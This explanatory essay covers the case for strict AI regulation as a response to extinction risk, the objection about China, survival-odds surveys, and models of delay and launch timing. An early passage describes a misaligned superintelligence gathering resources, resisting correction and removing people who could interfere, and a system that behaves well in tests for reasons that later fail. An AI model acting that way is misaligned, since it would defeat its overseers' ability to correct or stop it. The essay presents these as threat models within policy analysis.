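# Strict AI regulation as a response to extinction risk, and the objection about China

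## Where the argument came from and what a reader needs to know

Some people who study the risks of artificial intelligence think humanity will probably not survive the arrival of machines far more capable than people. A few of them conclude that governments should regulate AI development strictly enough to slow or stop it. They argue that even clumsy and expensive rules would be worth having if they postponed human extinction.

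The most common objection is that Western rules would bind only Western companies, so Chinese developers would pull ahead and build the same dangerous systems. Critics argue that the world would then be no safer, and that the countries that had adopted the rules would have less influence over what happened next.

People were already arguing both sides of this dispute on an internet forum in the spring of 2022. They had worked for years on making AI safe and had paid little attention to governments. A reader needs to know a few terms to follow their discussion.

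### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far better than any human expert in nearly every field. Writers in 2022 often used "AGI" for both, because many expected AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence. They usually expected this to happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the research faster.

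Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend, including in new situations. Developers train a modern system rather than writing its goals into it line by line. They adjust billions of internal numbers until its behaviour scores well, then judge from that behaviour what they have built. A system might behave well in every test for reasons that stop applying once it becomes more capable or its circumstances change. Developers cannot yet interpret the numbers well enough to rule that out.

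Compute is the computing power developers use to train and run AI systems. Most of it is in large data centres full of specialised chips. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time.

A person's survival odds are their estimate of the probability that humanity survives the arrival of superintelligence. This estimate is a judgement because no past cases exist to calculate it from, so people who agree on most of the facts can still give very different figures.

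Strict regulation means rules that aim to slow or stop the most advanced AI, such as a licensing office that can refuse applications, a limit on computing power, or a moratorium. Light regulation requires disclosure, testing and incident reports but lets development continue at about the same speed. The argument from extinction risk is a case for strict regulation, though "slowing down" can mean several things. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) includes slower progress in general, moving money and people from riskier work to safer work, and halting particular kinds of system until their makers can show that they are safe.

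### Why some researchers expect extinction

An AI can reach almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and has not been switched off. A superintelligence whose goals differed from its makers' intentions would therefore have reason to gather resources, resist correction and remove anyone able to interfere, and it would be better at all of this than the people trying to stop it. Engineers normally deal with mistakes by trying again, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of alignment research, argued in *AGI Ruin* that a failure with superintelligence would leave nobody to try again, so alignment has to work on "the first critical try". He did not call the problem impossible, and allowed that people might solve it with a century of unlimited retries. In *On AGI Ruin*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the pessimism also depends on the assumption that once one group can build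 such a system, others soon can too, so the first group has to succeed quickly as well. Mowshowitz found this plausible but was not confident of it.

### "Death With Dignity"

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and started LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk. On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published a post there titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". Yudkowsky wrote that MIRI had not solved alignment and knew it, and that other researchers' programmes were not expected to succeed in time either. At best, Yudkowsky thought, someone studying the inside of a dangerous system might give its owners a speculative warning, but the owners would carry on because competitors were close behind.

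Yudkowsky wrote in the post that if DeepMind and Anthropic both understood the danger and backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world instead, perhaps a year later. The objection about China is nearly the same argument, applied to countries instead of companies.

Yudkowsky put survival odds at about zero and proposed that people work for "dignity" instead of success. The word had a technical meaning. If *p* is the probability that humanity survives, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and Yudkowsky measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds. With logarithms to base 2, every doubling of the odds adds one unit, or bit:

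dignity = log₂( *p* / (1 − *p*) )

Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% earns about one bit, and so does raising it from 50% to roughly 67%. The scale gives people a reason to keep working when they expect to lose, and a lobbying campaign can earn credit on the same terms as a theorem. But it is a poor guide to how much good a project does, because the first improvement adds a tenth of a percentage point to humanity's chances and the second adds almost seventeen points. Yudkowsky plainly knew this, and recalled having worked hardest when the odds of survival had looked closer to even, since effort moved the probability most then.

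Readers had trouble telling how serious the post was, because of its date and a closing answer that suggested it might all be a joke. A colleague at MIRI explained in the comments, with Yudkowsky's endorsement, that only the title and that closing answer were joking. "Zero" loosely meant "very low", but the pessimism was real. Its degree varied even within MIRI. The colleague had surveyed the staff a year earlier, and the five researchers who replied put the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. The sample is small, but the answers imply survival odds from 2% to 34%, and someone who believes the odds are 34% has more to lose from a bad policy than someone who believes they are 2%.

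Hundreds of comments followed, many of them about morale. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, another forum member accepted the grim forecast for the sake of argument but objected that the mindset seemed demotivating and so unlikely to improve anyone's chances. A smaller group of readers asked why the technical work was the only plan if it was failing.

### From despair to regulation

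One commenter argued that if alignment is going to fail, the solution is to make sure that nobody builds AGI, and that governments might manage that. AGI research was expensive, the commenter reasoned, so companies would stop paying for it if the law took away the prospect of profit. A ban would also require sacrifices from a few firms rather than from whole populations, as measures against climate change or Covid do. The commenter thought a serious attempt at policy had a better than even chance of success, while Yudkowsky put the chance for alignment near zero.

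Other forum members pointed out that the estimate had little support. One asked what the ban would say, in enough detail to be a law, and who in a government office could tell AGI code from other code. Another suggested starting with an easier ban, on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The United States had suspended federal funding for some of that research but lifted the suspension after about three years.

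On 11 April 2022, ten days after Yudkowsky's post, Matthew Lowenstein published "The Regulatory Option: A response to near 0% survival odds" on LessWrong. Lowenstein wrote as an outsider with no technical training who had come to the alignment problem too late to learn the mathematics, and offered to take up lobbying unless readers could show that it was a bad idea. The title is a pun on financial options. A put option gives its holder the right to sell something at a fixed price before a certain date, and it keeps some value as long as time remains, even when the market has moved against the holder. Lowenstein thought humanity was in a similar position. Its chance of survival depended on both the state of alignment research and the time left before AGI, but in Lowenstein's view people had been working on the research and ignoring the time.

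Earlier forum posts about regulation were mostly about finding intelligent rules that would let AI research continue without endangering anyone. Lowenstein wanted rules that would obstruct the research, whether they were well or badly drafted. Lowenstein guessed that a sufficiently bloated bureaucracy would hold up AGI indefinitely in at least 5% of possible futures, but gave no derivation for that figure. In response to the objection about China, Lowenstein argued that a delay of even a few years is worth a great deal to people facing extinction, and that governments tend to copy one another's rules.

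The post drew about twenty comments, compared with more than five hundred on Yudkowsky's, and it would be hard to trace any law or campaign back to it. It is still a useful starting point because Lowenstein argued for strict regulation without softening the case for a political audience, and responded to the objection about China in the same short post.

### Why the alignment community had left regulation alone

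Lowenstein expected to hear that other people had already thought of this. They had, but most had considered it only briefly. In December 2022, Grace wrote that people worried about extinction tended to dismiss any plan to actively slow AI, even though they generally approved of not speeding it up. Grace was reporting conversations in one part of the field and acknowledged that the situation might be different in Washington. Others had the same impression. In *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy*, a LessWrong user writing as "Norman Borlaug" proposed deliberate overregulation and complained that the community had bet everything on placing a few alignment researchers inside the top laboratories.

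The most influential people in the circle regarded the difficulty as technical. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, which MIRI published in November 2021, somebody asked Yudkowsky whether the outlook was grim for technical or social reasons. He answered that the reasons were technical. Even several major governments acting together, he said, could not stop somebody else from building AGI between three months and two years later, unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it. When the questioner objected that this sounded like a failure of coordination, Yudkowsky replied that "relative to remotely plausible levels of future coordination, we have a technical problem." This is a forecast about politics, and the rest of his reply depends on it. If governments prove better at acting together than he supposed, the problem is no longer purely technical.

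Worries about rivals also discouraged people from proposing strict regulation. Grace took three concerns from the blogger Scott Alexander. The first was that pressure from safety advocates would mainly slow American work and the most careful companies, and let others win the race. The second was that coordinating the whole world looked close to hopeless, with some countries large, frightening and hard to talk to. The third was that a campaign against AI progress would betray friends inside the laboratories, whose goodwill the safety researchers wanted to keep. So the objection about China, or at least its general form, was one of the reasons so few people had proposed strict regulation, rather than a response to such proposals.

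Many forum members also disliked regulation on principle. They believed that the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether companies may sell new medicines, causes deaths by delaying treatments. Lowenstein agreed with them about the agency, but argued that regulators' ability to delay things was a reason to regulate AI, an industry Lowenstein thought should be slowed down.

Other motives were harder to defend in an argument. Grace mentioned people who hoped AI would arrive in time to lengthen their own lives, people who didn't want to look like Luddites, and people who associated "slowing down AI" with sabotage and terrorism. Grace also suspected that people habitually treated any measure short of a permanent halt as worthless. Grace's main complaint was that the same community had worked enthusiastically for years on the enormously difficult problem of designing a safe superintelligence,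 yet took the difficulty of slowing AI as a reason to change the subject. This is a fair criticism of how people divided their attention, but it doesn't settle whether regulation would succeed. Grace claimed only that the first guess should be "probably" and that the question deserved real thought.

Opinion shifted quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023, Yudkowsky's *Time* magazine article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* called for governments to enforce a worldwide halt. Readers argued over a passage saying states should be prepared to attack a data centre that defied the ban. In January 2024, less than two years after its co-founder Yudkowsky had told readers to plan on dying, MIRI (2024) reported far more discussion of extinction among policymakers than before and saw "a glimmer of hope" in this. It now expected to put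 policy and public communication ahead of research.

### The setting in December 2026

The dispute now has a much larger audience. AI models work unattended on software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, have solved open problems in mathematics, and do a growing share of the research used to build their successors. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a coordinated slowdown. Digital Journal's *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among those who publicly supported the idea. More than a thousand AI workers also petitioned the US government, according to the Straits Times's *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). Later that month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to open a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News's *Trump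 and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, warned that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

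## The argument from low survival odds, premise by premise

Matthew Lowenstein made the case for strict regulation in a few paragraphs and left some of its steps unstated. With the gaps filled in, the argument has five premises:

1. On the present course, humanity's survival odds are low.
2. At the present speed of AI development, researchers will not solve alignment before somebody builds AGI.
3. Strict regulation would slow AI development.
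4. Delay would raise the survival odds.
5. The gain in survival odds would be worth more than whatever the regulation costs.

Anyone who accepts all five premises should want governments to regulate strictly. People argue mostly about premise 1, but low survival odds alone don't lead to the conclusion. For example, a patient who will almost certainly die still has no reason to take a drug that doesn't work. Pessimists usually believe premise 1 because they believe premise 2, though someone could expect alignment to remain unsolved and still think AGI will be manageable. Premise 3 depends on how regulators behave in practice and can be assumed for now.

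### Who gives which odds

Published estimates range from nearly zero to nearly 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists probabilities of AI catastrophe that prominent people have given. Subtracting each from 100% gives rough survival odds.

| Person | Probability of catastrophe | Rough survival odds |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of MIRI | over 95% | under 5% |
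| Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety | over 80% | under 20% |
| Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy | 50% | 50% |
| Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | 46% | 54% |
| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | 10–30% | 70–90% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | 75–90% |
| Yoshua Bengio, Turing Award winner | 20% | 80% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, pioneer of neural networks | 10–20% | 80–90% |
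| Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum | 10% | 90% |
| Yann LeCun, Turing Award winner | under 0.01% | over 99.99% |

The subtraction is rough because these people were answering different questions. Amodei's figure, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which humanity might survive. The estimates also rest on different political assumptions, whereas Premise 1 concerns only the odds on the present course. Someone who expects governments to step in will give better odds of survival than someone who imagines a race without rules, even if they agree about the technology.

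Surveys include researchers who don't give interviews about extinction. The largest is now three years old, so its figures don't show current opinion. In late 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024), of whom 1,321 answered a question about the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high probabilities.

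The survey team varied the wording as a check. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, everyone who finished the survey answered two of four versions of the question about outcomes of this kind. The median was 5% on three versions and 10% on the other. Grace's team found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the version, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Among respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad ones.

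Critics complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking people for a probability of extinction itself promotes the idea. Agreement between the versions doesn't rule this out, since all four mention extinction or something close to it.

The choice of respondents seems to matter even more than the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% from the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, before the event began. The organisers had changed the question a little, adding the word "unimpeded" and offering ranges instead of a blank space, but people who choose to attend such an event are probably already more worried than most. In February 2026, 59 people who lead work on existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100,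 with answers ranging from 5% to 95%.

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people from the two camps for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The concerned group, all AI experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" (people with exceptional records in forecasting contests), put it at 0.12%.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts, superforecasters and members of the public estimated the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity. Deaths are easier to define than disempowerment, but a person could think such a catastrophe likely and still be sure humanity would survive it, so these estimates can't replace survival odds.

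*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes asking 241 language models from 33 developers the 2023 question. Language models learn from human writing, so their answer probably reflects what people have published and shouldn't count as an independent opinion.

Some sceptics reject this way of estimating the odds of survival. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that forecasts should start from base rates, and that the base rate of human extinction is zero. This is a fair reason to be wary of precise figures, but it is weak evidence of safety. Any species able to calculate its own extinction rate must have survived so far, so it would also get zero, and nobody has built a superintelligence before.

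Taken together, the surveys don't support premise 1 as a report of expert opinion. In 2023, the typical AI researcher put humanity's odds of survival at about 95%. The pessimists may still be right, but they have to defend their figure with arguments about alignment rather than by citing expert consensus.

Premise 2 compares the arrival dates of AGI and alignment. Forecasters disagree about the date for AGI. The 59 respondents to the February 2026 survey gave years from 2027 to 2045 for when AGI would have a 50% chance of existing, with a median of 2033. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts and superforecasters both expected AI to have a larger impact on society by 2040 than they had expected about nine months earlier.

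Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes another group of forecasters. Half expected human-level AI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their median forecasts for 2025 were mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research. This is some evidence that pessimists can judge the speed of progress, but accuracy in forecasting test scores a year ahead is little evidence about extinction. There are no comparable forecasts for alignment, partly because there is no agreed test for whether the problem has been solved. Premise 2 is fairly safe for someone who expects AGI in 2030, but less safe for someone who expects it in 2045.

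### Why low odds do not settle the matter

Let *s*₀ be the probability that humanity survives without strict regulation and *s*₁ the probability that it survives with it. Let *k* be the share of the future's value that regulation costs even if humanity survives, through lost growth, late cures or an overbearing state. If extinction is worth nothing and an unregulated future in which humanity survives is worth 1, then going without regulation has an expected value of *s*₀, and regulating has an expected value of *s*₁(1 − *k*). Regulation is worthwhile when

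*s*₁(1 − *k*) > *s*₀

The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Case | *s*₀ | *s*₁ | *k* | *s*₁(1 − *k*) | Regulate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor odds, very costly rules that help | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.015 | Yes |
| Good odds, cheap rules that help | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.874 | No |
| Poor odds, very costly rules that barely help | 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.50 | 0.0055 | No |
| Good odds, very cheap rules that help | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.911 | Yes |

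In the top two rows, regulation adds the same two percentage points to the chance of survival, yet the pessimist should accept rules that destroy half the value of the future and the optimist should refuse rules that destroy a twentieth of it. The reason is that the largest acceptable cost depends on the ratio of the two probabilities:

*k* < 1 − *s*₀/*s*₁

Raising the chance of survival from 0.01 to 0.03 triples it, which justifies giving up as much as two-thirds of the future's value. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.92 justifies giving up only about 2%. Lowenstein could therefore be so relaxed about badly drafted rules because someone who thinks humanity has almost no chance of surviving on the present course has little to lose if those rules make the future worse.

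The third row has the same poor odds as the first but the opposite answer, because the rules there hardly help. In the fourth row, even an optimist has good reason to regulate. So low odds are neither necessary nor sufficient for the conclusion, and the argument depends on how much the rules would help and what their downsides would be.

The harm from strict regulation, *k*, is hard to estimate, partly because it depends on whose future counts. If everyone who could ever live counts equally, *k* is mostly the risk that the rules become permanent or help to create a tyranny, because a twenty-year delay is a tiny part of a future that might last millions of years. The delay itself matters much more to someone who cares mainly about people now alive, since twenty years is a large share of the time those people have left.

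### When delay raises the odds

Premise 4 sounds obvious, since more time should mean more research. But it depends on what the regulation slows, as a simple model makes clear. Suppose alignment arrives at a constant yearly rate *a*, dangerous AI arrives at a constant yearly rate *d*, and whichever arrives first decides humanity's fate. The chance that neither has arrived after *t* years is e^(−(*a*+*d*)*t*). Multiplying this by *a* and adding up over all future times gives the chance that alignment comes first:

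survival = ∫₀^∞ *a* e^(−(*a*+*d*)*t*) d*t* = *a* / (*a* + *d*)

Suppose, again for illustration, that *a* is 0.01 and *d* is 0.1. Dangerous AI is then ten times as likely as alignment to arrive in any given year, and the probability of survival is 0.01/0.11, or 9%. Regulation that halves *d* without slowing alignment research raises this to 0.01/0.06, or 17%. Regulation that halves both rates would give people more time, since the average wait for one or the other would rise from about nine years to about eighteen, but the probability of survival would stay at 9%.

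A moratorium works differently from a general slowdown. Suppose a ban keeps dangerous AI from arriving for *T* years, after which it arrives at the old rate. Humanity now fails only if alignment doesn't arrive during the ban and then loses the race afterwards:

survival = 1 − e^(−*aT*) × *d* / (*a* + *d*)

With the same rates, a ten-year ban gives about an 18% chance of survival. If the ban also cuts alignment research to half speed while it lasts, the chance is still between 13% and 14%. The benefit disappears only if alignment research stops altogether. A ban could also let computing power and ideas accumulate, so that dangerous AI arrives faster once the ban ends. If alignment research continues at full speed during the ban but the danger rate doubles afterwards, the chance of survival is again about 14%.

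The model's assumptions are crude. The two rates are constant and independent, so having waited a long time makes neither event more likely to happen soon, and progress in AI never helps alignment. The model also treats solving alignment as equivalent to survival, although whoever solved it would still have to persuade everyone to use the solution. Any dangerous AI that arrives before then is assumed to be fatal. The model includes only one source of danger, whereas a second country outside the rules would add its own rate to *d*.

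The assumption of independence matters most. Many researchers think alignment is easier to study on systems that resemble the dangerous ones, which would make *a* rise as AGI approaches. A year of delay would then be worth more shortly before AGI than earlier, and rules that use up political patience early might waste that patience.

### Whether delay only postpones the end

Some critics argue that slowing AI development would only delay extinction. In the model, they are right if *a* is zero, meaning that researchers will never solve alignment, because the probability of survival is then zero at every value of *d* above zero. Even then, halving *d* from 0.1 to 0.05 would raise the average time until extinction from ten years to twenty, and ten more years of life for everyone on Earth would be an enormous benefit by the standards of any other public policy.

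*AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* (2023) replies more ambitiously that regulation need not be temporary. An aligned superintelligence in one laboratory doesn't by itself stop another laboratory from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky had suggested that the first aligned system would have to carry out a "pivotal act", such as destroying the chips that others would need, but no leading laboratory appears to be planning this. Governments would therefore have to keep nearly everyone from obtaining dangerous AI even after somebody had solved alignment. If they can do that, they can also keep it from everyone until developers can show that their systems are safe. On this view, lasting regulation prevents extinction, and alignment mainly lets people enjoy the benefits of superintelligence.

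In the comments on the post, one reader doubted that any state has ever been stable enough to enforce such a rule indefinitely. The reader also worried that a government with the necessary surveillance powers could use them against dissidents, and that nobody could remove it. The post's author expected much milder effects, with some companies and researchers losing the freedom to do certain things while democracy continued. Another reader argued that a permanent ban would be unnecessary because aligned AI with a head start in resources could defend humanity against later, dangerous systems.

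This dispute moves the difficulty from premise 4 to premise 5. Permanent regulation could raise *s*₁ far more than a delay of a few years could, but *k* could also grow much more. It would suit someone who puts the odds of survival at 1% better than someone who puts them at 80%.

### The objection from despair

Scott Garrabrant, an alignment researcher, argued that people who think everything is doomed should be especially careful not to do damage. If they are right, humanity probably loses whatever they do, so most of the hope lies in their being wrong. In that case, their own drastic acts could ruin things.

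The value inequality shows how much this matters. Suppose someone is 80% confident of the poor odds in the earlier table, where regulation raises the chance of survival from 0.01 to 0.03, and 20% confident of the good odds, where it rises from 0.90 to 0.92. Averaged over both views, the chance of survival is 0.188 without regulation and 0.208 with it. Rules that halve the future's value would reduce the expected value to 0.104, which is far worse than no regulation, even for someone this pessimistic. Rules that reduce the future's value by 5% would give 0.198, which is better than no regulation. The break-even reduction is a little under 10%. To accept the rules that halve the future's value, the person would have to be about 99% certain of the pessimistic view.

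The objection is therefore strong against rules that would be disastrous if the pessimists were wrong, but weak against moderate ones. It is also weak against someone whose stated odds already allow for error. A person who still puts the odds of survival at 1% after seriously considering that the optimists might be right sees very little chance of survival to protect.

Garrabrant was also talking about large acts that mistaken people take on their own. A law needs support from many people with different views, and a later legislature can usually repeal it. But in a forum discussion of Garrabrant's point, one participant thought that even legal measures could split the people worried about AI. The participant wrote that those who put the risk at 10% and those who put it above 80% had been natural allies until the second group began asking for rules that the first thought could cause catastrophe,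 either through totalitarianism or because governments would be worse at alignment than companies. Another participant answered that doctors rightly operate on patients who would otherwise die, even when the operation often goes badly.

### The people who would die waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the same medical comparison to argue for building superintelligence. He compares the technology to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that went well might cure most of what kills them. The argument surprised people who knew his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which introduced many readers to the danger.

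Bostrom's simplest model is a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If advanced medicine held everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07% a year, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching with a probability *x* of killing everyone then increases life expectancy when

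(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years instead of more than a thousand, the limit falls to 33%.

Few people propose never building superintelligence, so the more useful model is about timing. Each year of waiting lets safety research reduce the risk, but some people die who might have been saved. Bostrom writes *m*₀ for the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ for the rate afterwards (1/1,400), *p*₀ for the risk today and *r* for the continuous rate at which research reduces it. The delay that gives people now alive the longest expected lives is

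*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln( *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) )

and if this comes out negative, the best time to launch is now. Some of Bostrom's results are below.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Now | Now | Now | Now | Never |
| 1% | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
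| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |

Readers who remember only the 97% might take the paper as an answer to Yudkowsky, but the right-hand column is close to Yudkowsky's own estimate, and there the model favours long delays. The formula rearranges into a rule that explains why. If *P* is the current risk, another year of waiting is worthwhile as long as

*rP* > *m*₀(1 − *P*) − *m*₁

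The left side is the yearly fall in risk, and the right side is roughly the chance of dying that year multiplied by the chance that a launch would have succeeded. At a risk of 10%, safety research has to remove about 2.2 percentage points of risk a year to justify waiting, and at 50% it has to remove 1.2. At 99% the right side is negative, so waiting is better even if research achieves nothing. People who die during the delay lose very little if the launch would almost certainly have killed them anyway.

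Bostrom's argument is therefore much stronger against people who think the odds of survival are middling. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, someone who puts the risk at 25%, the top of Amodei's range, should want to wait just under three years, while someone who puts it at 10% shouldn't wait at all.

Bostrom then finds that the best delays become longer if people discount the future by 3% a year. If the risk starts at 80% and falls by 1% a year, the wait rises from 14 years to 76. A better quality of life after launch shortens the delays. In a version that also assumes people value each extra year of life less than the one before, a world that starts at 80% risk and reduces it by 10% a year should wait twelve and a half years, then launch with about a 21% chance of killing everyone.

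Another version drops the assumption that safety research proceeds at a constant speed. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once researchers can study a finished AGI before its full release. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and research cuts the risk by 10% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, at 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that. Under these assumptions, the best pause after AGI exists is 3.6 months for a starting risk of 20%, 1.3 years for 50% and 4.5 years for 95%. As a slogan, Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then be ready to pause before releasing it. This conflicts with regulation meant to slow progress toward AGI, unless the risk is very high.

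One weakness is the constant death rate of 2.5% a year. It gives an average of 40 more years of life, but it is about three times the share of the world's population that dies each year, because most deaths come late in life. The model therefore overstates the loss of life from the first years of a delay and understates the loss from later ones. Readers on LessWrong also noticed that Bostrom calculates how much longer people should wait if medicine greatly reduces deaths without superintelligence, but never estimates how likely that is.

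A larger limitation, and a deliberate one, is that Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive. In 2003 he had argued that even very long delays can be worthwhile for someone who also counts future generations, if the delays reduce existential risk. The choice of whom to count doesn't always change the answer this much. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the risk of launching against the other dangers that build up while humanity waits. He found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, though he thought selfish actors should accept a higher risk.

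The timing paper appalled the mathematician Olle Häggström. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), Häggström argued that Bostrom can't escape responsibility by calling the paper a partial analysis, because what a philosopher chooses to publish first also matters at a time like this. Häggström doubted that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for living to a thousand. They care about their descendants and about the world continuing, and a calculation of life expectancy leaves most of that out. Häggström would want the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched a superintelligence. In a forum discussion of the timing paper, Bostrom described its standpoint as one component of a fuller moral view and did not endorse it as the correct one.

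The objection about consent applies to both sides to some extent. A government that delays superintelligence also makes a choice for people who would have taken the gamble, including some who are too old or ill to wait. But unlike extinction, a delay leaves the decision open for those who survive it.

Bostrom draws no policy conclusion from the models and gives a long list of ways a pause could go wrong. Governments might impose it too early, and the public might lose patience before a pause would do the most good. They might write rules that add paperwork without reducing the danger, or turn a short moratorium into a permanent ban that nobody originally wanted.

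## How regulation slows a technology, and whether it would slow the right one

Premise 3 is that strict regulation would slow AI development. People who write rules for an industry usually try not to slow it. For example, they want to protect the water supply while still letting companies drill for gas, and they worry that a badly worded drug law could stop pharmacies from selling insulin. Lowenstein's 2022 proposal depended on dropping that worry, because vague wording, arbitrary officials and favours to special interests all help if the purpose is delay.

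Lowenstein satirically proposed an equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for AI, which legislators would load with every concern they had. Democrats could add discrimination against minorities, Republicans could add the promotion of non-binary gender identities, and anyone could add jobs or the flavour of chocolate. Each addition would give laboratories more forms to fill in and win the bill more votes, so Lowenstein thought a bad bill would be easier to pass than a careful one. Grace made a similar point seriously. She argued that people need to understand much less about a car or a country to break it than to make it run, so even rules written with little understanding should slow a broad field quite well.

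But slowing everything equally doesn't change the chance of survival, *a*/(*a* + *d*). Lowenstein's plan therefore works only if the rules delay dangerous AI more than they delay AI safety work.

### How approval rules slow an industry

Most laws let a company act and punish it later if it causes harm. An approval rule forbids the company to act until an official agrees, so harmless products wait along with dangerous ones. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process in the United States or Europe. He attributed part of that time to regulators' assumption that most candidate drugs don't work or aren't safe.

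Paperwork has a weaker effect. Lowenstein imagined laboratories losing a day a week to committee meetings about discrimination. If that cut all their work by a fifth, ten years of research would take twelve and a half, and a rich company could lose less time by hiring people to attend the meetings.

Uncertainty about the rules can slow a technology even more. If the requirements might change halfway through a project, investors can't tell what it will cost or when it will earn anything, and many put their money elsewhere. Researchers then leave too, and they don't always regroup elsewhere. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* gives the example of Bell Labs, which produced the transistor, information theory and the Unix operating system. Its research community fragmented after an antitrust case broke up the parent company in 1982, and AI Impacts thinks some technologies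 may have gone uninvented as a result, though nobody intended to prevent them.

American nuclear power combines several of these effects. In 1973, the Atomic Energy Commission forecast that reactors would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000, already less than it had forecast earlier. Their share has been about 20% since the late 1980s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over as regulator in 1975. No reactor begun after Shearon Harris, where construction started in 1978, entered service until Vogtle Unit 3 in 2023. Dozens begun earlier entered service in between, mostly in the 1980s, though one took 43 years and was not completed until 2016.

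AI Impacts blames the decline in nuclear construction on a "regulatory ratchet", in which regulators kept adding requirements until new plants were no longer worth building. One commenter under Lowenstein's post described how this can happen. Operators must keep radiation as low as they reasonably can, and if a plant becomes cheaper to run, they can reasonably spend more on shielding, so any saving may lead to a new requirement. Regulation probably explains only part of the decline, since demand for electricity also grew more slowly than planners had expected and high interest rates made large projects expensive.

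The American slowdown seems to have affected research elsewhere. According to AI Impacts, countries that still build reactors use designs from before 1970. China's experimental molten salt reactor is based on one that ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee from 1965 to 1969. Other countries were free to continue the research, but for decades none took it much further.

In a narrower example from medicine, Grace says the FDA banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Banning trials was enough to block a vaccine, because nobody can sell one without testing it on people first. At that rate, about 15 million people died over thirty years, though nobody knows how many a vaccine would have saved.

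Lowenstein answered critics who consider delays like this a scandal by imagining a drug company close to finishing a pill that would wipe out humanity. Everyone would then welcome the same agency's delays. The strep A ban also suggests that regulators could stop a frontier model by blocking its training run. Developers can't produce such a model without an enormous run, just as drug companies can't produce a vaccine without trials.

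### Where restraint failed

AI Impacts collected its cases to show that societies can hold back a technology without collapsing, and it acknowledges that most technologies face no such restraint. The cases therefore show that restraint is possible, but not how often attempts succeed.

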